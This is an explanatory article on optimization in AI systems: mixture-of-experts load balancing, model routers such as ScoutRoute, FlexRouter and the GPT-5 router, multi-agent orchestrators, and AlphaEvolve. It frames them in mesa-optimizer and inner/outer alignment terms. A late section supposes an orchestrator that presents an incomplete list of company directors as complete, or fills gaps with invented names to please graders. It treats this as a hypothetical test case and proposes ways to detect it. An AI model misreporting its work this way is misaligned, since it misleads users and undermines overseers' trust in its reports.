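$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \cdot \text{sign}(\bar{c} - c_i)$$

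An expert's routing bias falls by a small amount u, usually 0.001, when its load is above the average c̄, and rises by u when its load is below average. The update uses only batches the model has already processed, so it doesn't leak information about later tokens.

In the example, a bias of 0.7 for expert 2 raises the third token's score there to 3.2, above its score of 3 for expert 1. The second token stays with expert 1, because its biased score for expert 2 is 3.7, below its score of 4 for expert 1. Sending each token to the expert with its highest biased score now gives the best balanced assignment. The four tokens' highest biased scores add up to 16.9, so no assignment can have a higher biased total. Every balanced assignment sends two tokens to expert 2, so the bias adds 1.4 to its total. No balanced assignment can therefore have an original total above 16.9 − 1.4 = 15.5, and this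 one reaches it.

The bias lowers the crowded expert's score relative to the other's until the tokens sent to it fit the available places. *PMR* (2026), a more recent routing method, calls its own version a "congestion price". Any difference between the two biases from 0.5 to 1 would work here, and the update rule can reach one without using the scores. With u = 0.1, the difference grows by 0.2 per batch if the same four tokens keep coming, so the third token moves after three updates and the biases then stop changing. With u = 1, the first update moves the second token as well, the next brings both back, and the loads oscillate indefinitely. Wang, Gao and colleagues saw milder fluctuations in real training at a rate of 0.01, while a rate of 0.0001 was slow to correct the load.

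Their models with biases were also better balanced than models with an auxiliary loss. At one billion parameters, the busiest expert received 4% more than an equal share of the tokens with biases, and 72% more with the auxiliary loss. Perplexity was slightly lower with biases, at 9.50 compared with 9.56. Results were similar at three billion parameters.

### The theory behind the update

The price argument is an example of duality, a standard tool in optimization. For any set of biases, define

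$$\Phi(b) = \sum_t \big(\text{sum of the } K \text{ highest values of } s_{t,i} + b_i\big) - r \sum_i b_i,$$

where s_{t,i} is token t's score for expert i, K is the number of experts per token and r the number of places per expert. Φ can never be lower than the total score of the best balanced assignment. Neitemeier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts*, prove that the lowest value of Φ is equal to that total, and that under the biases that achieve it, the best assignment gives every token one of its top-K sets. Finding the right biases therefore amounts to solving the assignment problem.

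Han and Zhong interpret DeepSeek's update as a shortened primal-dual method, which alternates between improving an assignment (the primal step) and its prices (the dual step). Here the primal step routes a batch by biased scores, and the dual step updates the biases. The program runs both steps once per batch instead of repeating them until they converge. If the scores never change, any token that switches experts moves to one in a lighter load category, for example from an overloaded expert to a balanced one. Under the same condition, every expert eventually comes within E − 1 tokens of its target and stays there. In their experiments the target was about 24,600 tokens and E was 64, so the balance would be nearly perfect. But the guarantee also requires u to be so small that no two tokens make the same switch at once, and in real training the scores change with every batch. Han and Zhong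 have a separate result for random scores, but it relies on updates that shrink over time, while DeepSeek's stay the same size.

Like Wang, Gao and colleagues, they found in their own experiments that biases gave better predictions than the auxiliary loss, with a validation loss of 3.654 against 3.690. But in their models, unlike in that study, the auxiliary loss gave better balance. They measured the average imbalance, not the worst, and their best auxiliary-loss run used a coefficient of 1, a thousand times the one Wang, Gao and colleagues used in their main comparison.

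### What large models use

DeepSeek used the bias update for its large open models V3 and V4, along with a slight auxiliary loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single sequence (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). *Slicing and Dicing* reports that biases alone gave worse models than an auxiliary loss and that combining the two worked best. These results are less favorable to the bias update than the 2024 experiments were. In its first few MoE layers, V4 selects experts with a fixed formula based on the token's identity instead of learned scores.

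Another large open model, Kimi K3, uses a version of quantile balancing, according to Neitemeier and colleagues. This method calculates the biases directly instead of adjusting them in small steps. For each expert, it finds the smallest bias that would put the expert in each token's top K, then sets the bias at the level that would give the expert its fair share of the batch's tokens. The next batch uses the new biases.

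### The balancer as an optimizer

BASE is the clearest optimizer among these methods. Its solver searches the possible assignments for one with a high total score, so it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, while the token router does not. The bias update can reach the same assignment without comparing alternatives. It adjusts a number in response to the load, much like a thermostat, so it is control in Demski's terms, even though it settles at the solution to an optimization problem. Expert choice mostly sorts, apart from the variant that uses a linear program. With the auxiliary loss, gradient descent does the optimizing.

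In every case, engineers wrote both the objective and the procedure that optimizes it in code. They chose either to maximize the total score under equal loads or to penalize unequal loads, and anyone with the training code can read and change that choice. Gradient descent supplies the scores, but it did not find the solver. It also does not set the biases, which receive no gradient, as *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) notes. The balancer is therefore not a mesa-optimizer and has no hidden objective to align.

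The solver maximizes a sum of scores that come from trained weights, so the engineers wrote only part of its objective, and it might maximize something nobody intended. However, it can only move tokens between the experts of one layer, so bad scores lead to a bad assignment rather than a plan. The finished BASE model does not include the solver, and the bias method leaves only a set of constants.

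The more realistic problem is that equal load may be the wrong goal. If all four tokens in the example had scores of 5 and 1, as might happen in a batch of only program code, equal loads would reduce the total score from 20 to 12. A bias also could not split the tokens, because they would all switch experts together. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) also warns that stronger balancing can harm the main task when it conflicts with specialization.

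How much this matters in practice is uncertain. Neitemeier and colleagues trained models with 7.5 billion parameters in which biases kept the load fairly even over a whole training step, but the busiest expert in a small local batch still had over six times its fair share. An extra correction reduced this to about four and a half times. After 100 billion tokens of training, the corrected model was worse at prediction on average, but in a separate comparison at 500 billion tokens, a model with a variant of the correction was slightly more accurate. They trained each model only once, so the small differences may be noise.

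Even an optimal assignment is only as good as the scores it uses, and balancing does not show routers how the experts they passed over would have performed. If equal load is the wrong goal, the problem is closer to outer alignment, and engineers can fix it by rewriting the formula. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V2 had already done this by balancing load between processors as well as between experts, since experts on the same processor can have unequal loads without slowing down other processors.

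## Routers that choose among whole models

Load balancing happens mostly during training, but each time a user sends a query, a model router explicitly compares how well whole models would answer it. The models usually differ in price as well as ability. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FlexRouter*, describe the aim as maximizing answer quality within a compute budget, and note that no single model is best at every task.

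### Predicted quality minus cost

A simple model router has a learned predictor and a rule. For a query x, the predictor estimates q̂_i(x), the probability that model i would answer correctly. The rule then subtracts a penalty for the model's cost c_i and picks the highest result:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \big(\hat q_i(x) - \lambda c_i\big)$$

The number λ sets how much success the router will give up to save a cent. Suppose three models are available:

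| Model | Predicted success | Cost in cents | Score if λ = 0.05 | Score if λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.695 | 0.699 |
| Medium | 0.85 | 1 | **0.80** | 0.84 |
| Large | 0.92 | 5 | 0.67 | **0.87** |

With λ at 0.05, one cent counts for as much as five percentage points of success, so a correct answer is worth 20 cents. The large model costs four cents more than the medium one and would have to be 20 points better to justify that, but it is only 7 points better. With λ at 0.01, a correct answer is worth a dollar, four cents count for only four points, and the large model scores highest. The large model scores higher than the medium one when a correct answer is worth more than about 57 cents. The small model scores highest only when a correct answer is worth less than 6 cents.

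A company could raise λ until its average spending fits a fixed budget. A higher λ makes the router less likely to choose an expensive model, much as the bias makes a crowded expert less likely to be chosen.

### Estimating each model's chances

Bharucha and Pandhare (2026), in *ScoutRoute*, built a router for five open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, including a specialist in mathematics and one in program code. A small "scout" model reads the query once, and the router compresses the scout's hidden vector into a shorter vector e. For each candidate, a logistic regression then computes

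$$P_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot e + b_i),$$

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted these regressions to records of which candidates had answered 30% of the benchmark questions correctly, and tested the router on the rest.

The router picks the candidate with the highest score, but on mathematics and code it keeps the specialist unless another candidate scores higher by more than a set margin. The rule has no cost term. On commonsense and general-knowledge questions, the router replaces P_i with a measure of the scout's confidence. As the formula is written, this measure is the same for every candidate, so it cannot rank them. Only the router's handling of mathematics and code is therefore a clear case of comparing predictions.

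ScoutRoute answered 67.8% of the test questions correctly, compared with 35.5% for picking a model at random. An oracle that always picks a model with the correct answer, when there is one, would reach 82.7%. The comparison does not include always using the best single model, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from matching queries to models and how much from avoiding the weak ones.

The estimates are also rough: the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual rate of correct answers was 0.13 to 0.24, depending on the scout. In the example above, the medium and large models are only 0.07 apart, so such errors could easily reverse the choice, although an error shared by all the candidates would not change the ranking. On coding problems, ScoutRoute chose another model over the specialist 28% of the time, and only 16% of those answers were correct, compared with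 67% when it used the specialist. Some of those problems may have been too hard for the specialist as well, so these figures do not show how often choosing another model was a mistake.

### Choosing a set of models

Some systems send a query to several models and leave a person or a checking program to pick the best answer. Choosing the models with the highest individual scores can be wasteful in these systems, because those models may fail on the same queries. Two models that are each right 80% of the time and fail on the same queries give only an 80% chance of at least one correct answer. Replacing one of them with a model that is right 70% of the time, but whose failures are independent of the other's, raises that chance to 94%.

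Wei and colleagues designed FlexRouter to take this into account. It learns a vector for each model and uses it both to estimate q_i, the model's competence on the query, and to measure K_ij, the similarity between models i and j. It combines them in a matrix L with entries L_ij = q_i q_j K_ij, and scores a set of models by the determinant of the part of L that belongs to the set. For two models this is

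$$\det L_{\{i,j\}} = q_i^2\, q_j^2\, (1 - K_{ij}^2),$$

which is high when both models are competent and they are unlike each other. If models A, B and C have competences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.7, A and B have a similarity of 0.95, and C has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them, then A and B together score 0.06 while A and C score 0.38.

Training treats the determinants as relative probabilities of drawing each set. If F is the set of models that got a training query wrong, the probability of drawing a set with no correct model is det(I + L_F)/det(I + L), where I is the identity matrix. Training lowers this probability, which doesn't require anyone to specify the ideal set for the query.

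When a new query arrives, FlexRouter searches for a set with a large determinant. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for large pools, and the program builds the set greedily instead. It starts with the most competent model and repeatedly adds the one that multiplies the determinant by the largest factor. Because every q is below 1, these factors are also below 1, and each addition makes the determinant smaller. Maximizing the determinant alone would therefore never add a second model. The program uses a separate rule to decide the size of the set, stopping at ten models or when the next factor falls below a chosen fraction of the first. With that fraction at 0.2, it would select A, add C and stop before B.

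Wei and colleagues tested FlexRouter on recorded results from thousands of models. With 5,000 models to choose from, its sets of up to ten included a correct model for 99.1% of queries on average, compared with 98.0% for a router that scored models separately. With 3,811 models and harder benchmarks, the figures were 86.3% and 83.3%. Separate scoring did better on the MATH benchmark, perhaps because a few specialist models are strong there. In a test on the larger pool, a stopping fraction of 0.2 reduced the average set from 10 models to 6.4 and the share of queries covered from 98.9% to 97.7%. These percentages measure coverage rather than accuracy, because the correct answer still has to be picked out from the others.

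### The GPT-5 router

The best-known model router arrived in ChatGPT with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. OpenAI's system card describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them based on the conversation's type and complexity, the need for tools, and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router continuously on when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness. Smaller versions of the models took over once a user reached a usage limit.

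OpenAI did not publish the router's design or training method, as *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* points out. The router may predict each model's quality and compare the predictions, or it may classify queries as easy or hard.

Many users had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model, and Fortune (2025) reported that many blamed the router for disappointing answers. OpenAI soon let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes. In September it gave routing a second purpose. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system might move sensitive and emotional conversations to a more careful model, one message at a time (quoted in Willison 2025). At first OpenAI sent conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models. According to its *Model Release Notes*, on October 3 it began sending them to an updated GPT-5 Instant, which handled them equally well and answered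 faster.

The general router lasted only four months for most users. On December 11, 2025, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT release notes* that it was ending automatic switching to reasoning on the Free and Go plans "to maximize choice". Users on those plans then got the fast model unless they asked for more reasoning. In mid-2026, with GPT-5.5, OpenAI still offered automatic switching as an option users could turn off.

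OpenAI had said at launch that it planned to merge the models, and a year later it largely did. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), one model gave Plus and Pro subscribers both quick and deeper answers from August 6, 2026, and they set the amount of thinking with a slider. OpenAI kept this arrangement with GPT-6 in October, except that the highest setting, Pro, uses a different model.

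Some automatic decisions remained in late 2026. On the Business plan, ChatGPT can add reasoning to a quick answer unless the user changes a setting, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. On Enterprise and Edu plans, it no longer does so except in workspaces set up for medical routing, but older models may still route requests for safety or personal finance, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*. For most people, though, the choice between models has been replaced by a choice of how long one model should think, which they make themselves.

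### How small a search can be

The router in the worked example meets the strict definition of an optimizer because it scores three candidates against an objective written in its code and picks the best. But a token router also scores its candidates and picks the highest, and ScoutRoute's regressions use the same arithmetic as a token router, multiplying a learned row by a hidden vector and adding a constant. If only one of the two routers is an optimizer, the difference must be in what their scores represent.

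A ScoutRoute probability estimates a result that anyone can check by running the model. Bharucha and Pandhare fitted the estimates to the results of all five candidates, which the standard training of a token router does not do. In the worked example, the objective is also separate from the estimates, so a price change can alter the router's choice without retraining. Suppose a company trained a classifier to copy the router's choices with λ at 0.05. Both would send the query to the medium model. If the large model's price then fell from 5 cents to 2, its score would rise to 0.82 and the router would switch to it immediately, but the classifier would keep choosing the medium model until someone retrained it. Before the price change, nobody could have told the two apart by their choices. For the same reason, the GPT-5 router's behavior does not settle whether it searched.

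The search is tiny. By the measure Hubinger and colleagues use, picking one of three models takes about 1.6 bits. Picking ten of 5,000 takes about 101 bits, although FlexRouter examines at most 50,000 additions as it builds its set and may miss the best one. But how strongly a system optimizes depends on how well its scores track the result it is meant to achieve, as well as on how many options it rules out. The token router in Qwen3-30B-A3B makes a choice of about 40 bits by the same count, although its scores are a poor guide to results on hard tokens.

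The definition sets no minimum number of options, so a three-way router counts as an optimizer, but this implies little about what the router can do. It can choose only among the models its developers listed, and it doesn't plan beyond the current query. At worst, it sends the query to a model that answers badly, expensively or, if that model has weaker safeguards, dangerously. Systems that construct their own options, such as plans, can fail in ways that nobody listed in advance.

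### Wrong estimates and wrong objectives

A model router can choose badly because its predictions about the models are wrong or because its objective is wrong. Suppose the large model's real chance of success in the example is 0.80, not the predicted 0.92. With λ at 0.01, its score should be 0.75, below the medium model's 0.84, but the router still picks it. More records of how the large model does on similar queries would correct this. Such errors affect the choices more than the predictor's average accuracy suggests, because the router is more likely to pick a model when the predictor overrates it. They are also harder to correct after release, because users mostly react to the model that answered, which gives the router little information about how the others would have done. The token router has a more severe form of the same problem.

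More data does not help if the objective is wrong. Suppose the predictor estimates how likely the user is to be pleased, and users dislike waiting. The estimates might be 0.88 for the small model, 0.86 for the medium one and 0.80 for the large one. With λ still at 0.01, the router picks the small model, although that model is the least likely to be correct. Better estimates of user satisfaction would only make the router choose it more consistently.

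The GPT-5 router could have had this problem, since two of its three published signals, model switches and preferences, measure satisfaction. A user who receives a confident but false answer may see no reason to switch. The third signal, measured correctness, would count against such answers, but OpenAI has not published how it weighted the signals, so there is no way to tell how far the router favored pleasing answers over correct ones. In January 2026, OpenAI itself reduced the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 because, according to its release notes, users preferred faster responses.

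FlexRouter's objective has a different weakness, which is clearest on WinoGrande, a benchmark where every question has two possible answers. Any two models that disagree will cover the correct answer, so a router can do very well by finding models that disagree, even if neither is reliable. FlexRouter covered the correct answer on 99.8% of these questions with up to ten models, but whoever receives the models' answers still has to choose between the two options.

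None of these failures is inner misalignment. In the worked example and in FlexRouter, people wrote the form of the objective and the procedure that compares the options, and training supplied only the estimates. (Language models trained by reinforcement learning to call other models, such as xRouter, lack this clean division.) An objective that rewards satisfaction or disagreement instead of correctness is an outer alignment problem, and developers can correct it by changing what the predictor estimates or how the rule combines the estimates.

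## Orchestrators that work from a prompt

An orchestrator decides how to divide a task, what to tell each subagent and when to stop, so unlike a model router, it makes up its own options. The pattern goes back at least to *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023), in which ChatGPT split a user's request into tasks and used the descriptions on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, to pick a model for each task. After the models ran, ChatGPT summarized their results in one response.

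### One query through Anthropic's system

Anthropic describes a query for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A single agent failed because it searched slowly, one step at a time. The multi-agent system found the answer by dividing up the work.

The lead agent receives the query and a system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic's engineers wrote. Before it acts, it reasons in writing about which tools fit the task, how complex the query is, how many subagents to create and what each should do. It saves its plan to memory because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens in its context window (the text a model can take in at once).

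Next, the lead agent writes the instructions. For this query, it might give each subagent a different group of companies and ask for a list of directors with the source of each name. Anthropic's engineers found that a subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. When they let the lead agent write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

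The lead agent usually starts three to five subagents at once. Each one runs several searches in parallel, then judges the results in writing and refines its next query. In the version Anthropic described, the lead agent had to wait for the whole group to finish. It could not redirect a subagent that had gone wrong, and one slow search delayed everything else. After the subagents return their findings, the lead agent starts more subagents if some companies are still missing, and otherwise writes the answer.

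In early versions, some agents created 50 subagents for a simple query, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, or distracted one another with updates. Anthropic responded mainly by rewriting the prompts to have the lead agent use one agent and 3–10 tool calls for simple fact-finding, two to four subagents for a direct comparison, and more than ten for complex research. Testers also noticed that the agents tended to choose websites built to rank well in search engines over academic papers, so the engineers added advice on judging sources.

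### When delegation pays

On Anthropic's internal research test, Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% higher when it directed subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 than when it worked alone. Anthropic's single agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many. The company thinks multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the differences in performance.

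If that is the reason, the advantage should shrink when a single agent can use as many tokens, and on some tasks it disappears. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave one agent and five multi-agent designs the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that required several facts in sequence. With 500 tokens, the single agent answered 39.0% correctly on average and the best multi-agent design 38.0%. The single agent did clearly worse only with 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning in any design.

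Tran and Kiela also have a theoretical argument. If C is everything a single agent has in its context, M is the messages that agents pass on from it, and Y is the correct answer, then

$$I(Y; C) \ge I(Y; M),$$

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the text it summarizes. But this guarantees an advantage only to an agent that uses its whole context perfectly, and real models overlook things in long or cluttered texts. The inequality also compares the messages with a context that already contains all the evidence. In the search for board members, the subagents bring in pages that the lead agent has never read, and a single agent might run out of room before it had read them all.

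An orchestrated system can still outperform a single agent when both have the same budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and design with matched limits on computation. A system with an orchestrator scored 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, about the same on web browsing and 50% lower on planning in the game Minecraft. To craft a wall in Minecraft, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. The orchestrated system used up its budget on coordination, assigning one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see.

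*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains such differences by drawing a task as a graph. Each step is a point, and an arrow runs from one step to a later one if the later decision would be noticeably worse without the earlier step. A *bridge edge* is an arrow whose removal splits the graph in two. It marks a good place to delegate, because only one result has to pass between the two parts.

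Suppose a task has ten steps of equal length and each step rereads all the earlier ones. A single agent rereads 0 + 1 + … + 9 = 45 steps. If a bridge edge divides the task into two halves of five steps, and a separate agent does each half, each agent rereads 0 + 1 + … + 4 = 10 steps from its own half. The second agent also rereads one result from the first half at each of its five steps, so the total is 10 + 10 + 5 = 25. With more edges between the halves, the second agent would need more of the first one's work, and the saving would shrink. The calculation also assumes the graph is known in advance, but an orchestrator has to guess where a task will divide before any agent has carried it out.

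Yuan and colleagues ran a single agent and three existing multi-agent methods on four benchmarks, with a limit of four agents. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the scores were:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent | Multi-agent methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 76.7 | 67.5–71.5 |
| NL2Repo | Writing a whole code repository | 48.7 | 41.0–47.4 |
| Deep Research Bench II | Research reports | 51.5 | 48.4–54.4 |
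| AgentIF-OneDay | Everyday tasks | 53.6 | 52.7–65.9 |

Delegation hurt on both kinds of programming task and mostly helped on the other two. Examining the runs afterwards, the researchers found fewer bridge edges in the programming tasks. The everyday tasks had 2.8 on average, enough to divide a task into about four parts, and the researchers' own delegation method did best with up to four agents. These results do not fit Kim and colleagues' rule of thumb that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent solves more than 45% of a benchmark. The structure of a task seems a better guide than its difficulty to whether delegation helps, although the two studies used different models and scoring.

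Even well-chosen delegation may only make an agent faster. In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote an ideal delegation plan for each of 166 office and research tasks and gave the plans to a DeepSeek model. The model followed them closely but solved about as many tasks as it did alone. Judging from their indices, it took about 13% fewer steps on the tasks it solved, at roughly three times the cost. Without such plans, most of the open-weight models they tested solved more tasks when they could delegate, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 solved fewer. Not all of the gains came from subagents, since the main agent had done the whole task itself in 305 of the 625 cases the researchers classed as beneficial.

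Stronger models may also need less help. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports that a separate planner helped weaker models modestly, and helped less as the models improved. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had to build software that serves a language model to users, and were scored on the hourly income the software would earn per processor. Neither model created a subagent when allowed to. When the researchers required at least five delegated tasks, Opus's score rose from $7.31 to $10.32 and GPT's fell from $9.70 to $2.09, while the cost of running the agents rose by 60–80%. Each figure apparently comes from a single run, so Opus's gain may be luck. Opus scored $11.07 with a lower reasoning setting and no subagents.

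### Where the goal, the loop and the weighing are

The goal of an orchestrated system is written in text that anyone with access can read. The user's request specifies what to find, and the developers use the system prompt to add what they want, such as reliable sources and a reasonable number of subagents.

The loop is in ordinary code. It calls the lead model, runs the subagents that the model asks for, adds their reports to the model's context and calls it again, until the model ends the research. This code does not rank plans. (Some scaffolds do generate several candidates and score them, which makes the loop itself a search.)

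If anything compares plans, it must therefore be the model, either in its written reasoning or in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. The written reasoning improves performance. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) tested an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. With written reasoning, it scored 23.0, 23.0 and 23.6 when its subagents had 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, respectively. Letting it reason helped more than replacing it with a model four times as large. This doesn't show that the model compares plans, because thinking through a single plan can also improve performance.

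### Comparing plans or continuing a pattern

An orchestrator could divide the search for board members by company or by type of source, such as regulatory filings and company websites. An orchestrator that compares plans would estimate how complete each plan would be and how many resources it would use, then choose one. Another might divide the work by company simply because its training texts usually divide such lists that way. Both could send identical instructions to their subagents.

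One way to tell whether an orchestrator compares plans or follows a habit is to change which plan is best, as with the price change that distinguished the model router from a classifier trained to copy it. For example, an investigator could mention in the prompt that a single database lists every director. An orchestrator that compares plans should then use the database instead of creating subagents, while one that follows a habit would probably still create them. Creating subagents anyway is stronger evidence of a habit than using the database is of comparing plans, because a model may also have learned a habit of using a database whenever a prompt mentions one.

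Ding and colleagues provide a rough version of this test. They judged that delegation would be useful in 89 of their tasks and unnecessary in the other 77. Their error rates show how often each model delegated in the two groups:

| Model | Delegated when useful | Delegated when unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.2% | 93.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 91.1% | 64.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.7% | 29.8% |
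| Kimi K3 | 49.5% | 16.8% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 20.3% | 9.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol delegated almost every time, whether or not the task called for it, which looks much more like a habit than the result of comparing plans. The other models distinguished between the groups of tasks, but they could have done so by recognizing a type of task, without comparing plans. The researchers' judgment about when to delegate is also not the only reasonable one. They favored working in parallel and keeping bulky information away from the main agent, but a model might have given more weight to cost.

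The habit of delegating also depends on the prompt. Ding and colleagues gave the main agent rules and examples for delegating. When they replaced a DeepSeek model's general-purpose subagents with specialists, such as a financial analyst, the model's rate of unnecessary delegation rose from 9% to 57%. In *Singularity-Bench*, by contrast, GPT-6.1 Sol repeatedly wrote itself reminders not to use subagents unless someone explicitly asked. Following this rule requires no estimate of whether subagents would help.

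Written records sometimes show a model considering two plans. When researchers required GPT-6.1 Sol to delegate, it gave its 18 subagents separate parts of the existing server to improve. One subagent considered a redesign and advised against it as too large a change, and the main agent kept the old design. Working alone, the same model had chosen a redesign within the first hour, and after two hours that version measured $4.26, twice what the patched server eventually earned. The orchestrator apparently relied on the subagent's advice instead of testing both designs. It ran only 8 full-length tests, compared with 21 when it worked alone, and used more than a quarter of its tool calls to coordinate subagents.

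A written comparison may also be a justification for a choice the model would have made anyway. An investigator could check this by editing the reasoning, for instance by swapping the estimates for two plans, and seeing whether the model then chooses the other plan. If the choice never changes, the written comparison does not determine it.

Activations are harder to read, and most research on planning inside language models concerns single words. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model is planning only if it has an internal representation that both causes it to produce a particular later word and shapes the words leading up to it. It is not enough that a researcher can predict the later word from the activations, because that would also be possible with a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 without planning anything.

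The researchers gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" instead of "a", a model has to anticipate "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model usually succeeded, and its activations contained features for the word "accountant". When the researchers switched such features off, the model became less likely to write "an". When they amplified the features in cases where a model had failed, "an" became more likely.

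Longer plans were rare. In rhyming couplets, the larger models carried the required sound over from the first line, but that sound had little systematic effect on the words leading up to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which represented "rabbit" in advance as a rhyme for "grab it" and wrote a line about hunger that led up to it. Other researchers disagree about how common such planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, whereas *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the small model Gemma-2-2B improvised on a rhyming task where Claude had planned. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as evidence. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information about future text that a researcher can detect from information that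 affects what the model writes.

These studies show that some models plan for a particular word before they write it. They do not test whether a model represents two ways of dividing a task, estimates how each would turn out and picks the better one. The models whose internals researchers can study in this way are also much smaller than the ones companies use as orchestrators.

### Aligned with which objective?

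A prompted orchestrator can compare options against an objective in writing, but it often seems to follow habits or rules instead, and nobody has shown whether it also makes such comparisons in its activations. The objective, if it uses one, comes at least partly from the prompt. People wrote the prompt and the loop, but gradient descent found the weights that do any comparing of plans. In this respect, the orchestrator is closer to a mesa-optimizer than the token router, the load balancer or the model router are.

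The maze agent's base objective, reaching a door, was also the task its designers wanted done. Training instead selected an orchestrator's weights for predicting text, and then usually for giving responses that people or automated graders scored highly on a wide range of tasks. Some models are also trained as orchestrators, but a developer can give the role to a model without that training. The goal concerning the directors of technology companies is not part of the base objective. It first appears in the user's request, after training has ended.

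Suppose the orchestrator covers 60 of 70 companies and presents the list as complete. It has failed the user, but it may have satisfied the system prompt if the developers asked it to limit its effort. It may even have done what training rewarded, if the graders seldom checked whether lists were complete. In that case, the model could be perfectly aligned with its base objective and still mislead the user. The fault would be in what the graders rewarded, which is a problem of outer alignment.

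The base objective is connected to the prompt indirectly, through training that rewards models for following instructions. One possible mesa-objective is therefore to do whatever the prompt asks, and its content would change with every request. Another is to produce work that looks good to a grader. The two would lead to the same behavior wherever graders could tell good work from bad, just as seeking doors and seeking red things did in the training mazes.

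To separate the two objectives, an investigator needs a request for which they would lead to different behavior, such as one that includes a company whose directors no subagent can find. A model that pursues the request should report the gap, while one that pursues a good impression might fill it with plausible names. Invented names would not prove that the model has the second objective, because language models also make up facts by mistake, and an orchestrator might complete the list out of habit, without pursuing anything. The maze agent was easier to interpret because it navigated competently to the wrong object. To provide comparable evidence, an orchestrator would have to show the same competence, for example by telling its subagents, across many unrelated requests, to stop checking as soon as a list looked complete.

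## Scaffolds that run a search or a feedback loop

In some scaffolds, the language model proposes candidates, and an ordinary program scores them, keeps the best and prompts the model for more. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the best-known example, which improves computer programs through a process modeled on natural selection. The code around a prompted orchestrator also calls the model repeatedly, but it does not rank the model's plans.

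### One round of AlphaEvolve

Suppose a mathematician wants to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible, without creating a triangle or a closed loop of four lines. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, use this problem to explain the method. The user writes a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a piece of code that runs any candidate program and scores the result. Here the score could be the number of lines, minus a penalty for every triangle and four-line loop. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

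1. A sampler picks some of the higher-scoring programs from a database and puts them in a prompt, along with the user's advice.
2. Gemini models suggest changes to the code. A fast model supplies a wide range of ideas, and a stronger one supplies more carefully developed ideas.
3. The evaluator runs the changed programs and scores them.
4. The database keeps the programs that work and score well, and these can become the parents of later programs.

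The best answer to this problem is a known arrangement with 175 lines, the Hoffman–Singleton graph. A simpler search would add or remove one line at a time and keep every improvement. Georgiev and colleagues search among programs instead because elegant arrangements can often be described in short programs, unlike most of the many mediocre ones where a simple search gets stuck. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve also keeps its database varied, for example by considering the length and complexity of programs as well as their scores. The loop does not change the language models' weights. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts this with TTT-Discover, which adapts a model's weights to the problem it is working on.

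For most problems, Georgiev and colleagues evolved programs that run their own search. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far, and its score is that of the best construction it finds. One slow call to a language model can therefore lead to millions of quick trials.

These evolved programs are optimizers that another optimizer found, so under a literal reading of the definition they are mesa-optimizers. When AlphaEvolve searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, it rewrote a procedure based on gradient descent, and the changes included a new loss function, which is the procedure's own objective. That function could differ from what the evaluator measures, but anyone can read it. The evaluator also scores the resulting multiplication method regardless of which loss produced it, so a bad loss function would mostly waste computing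 time.

### Results, and how much the loop contributes

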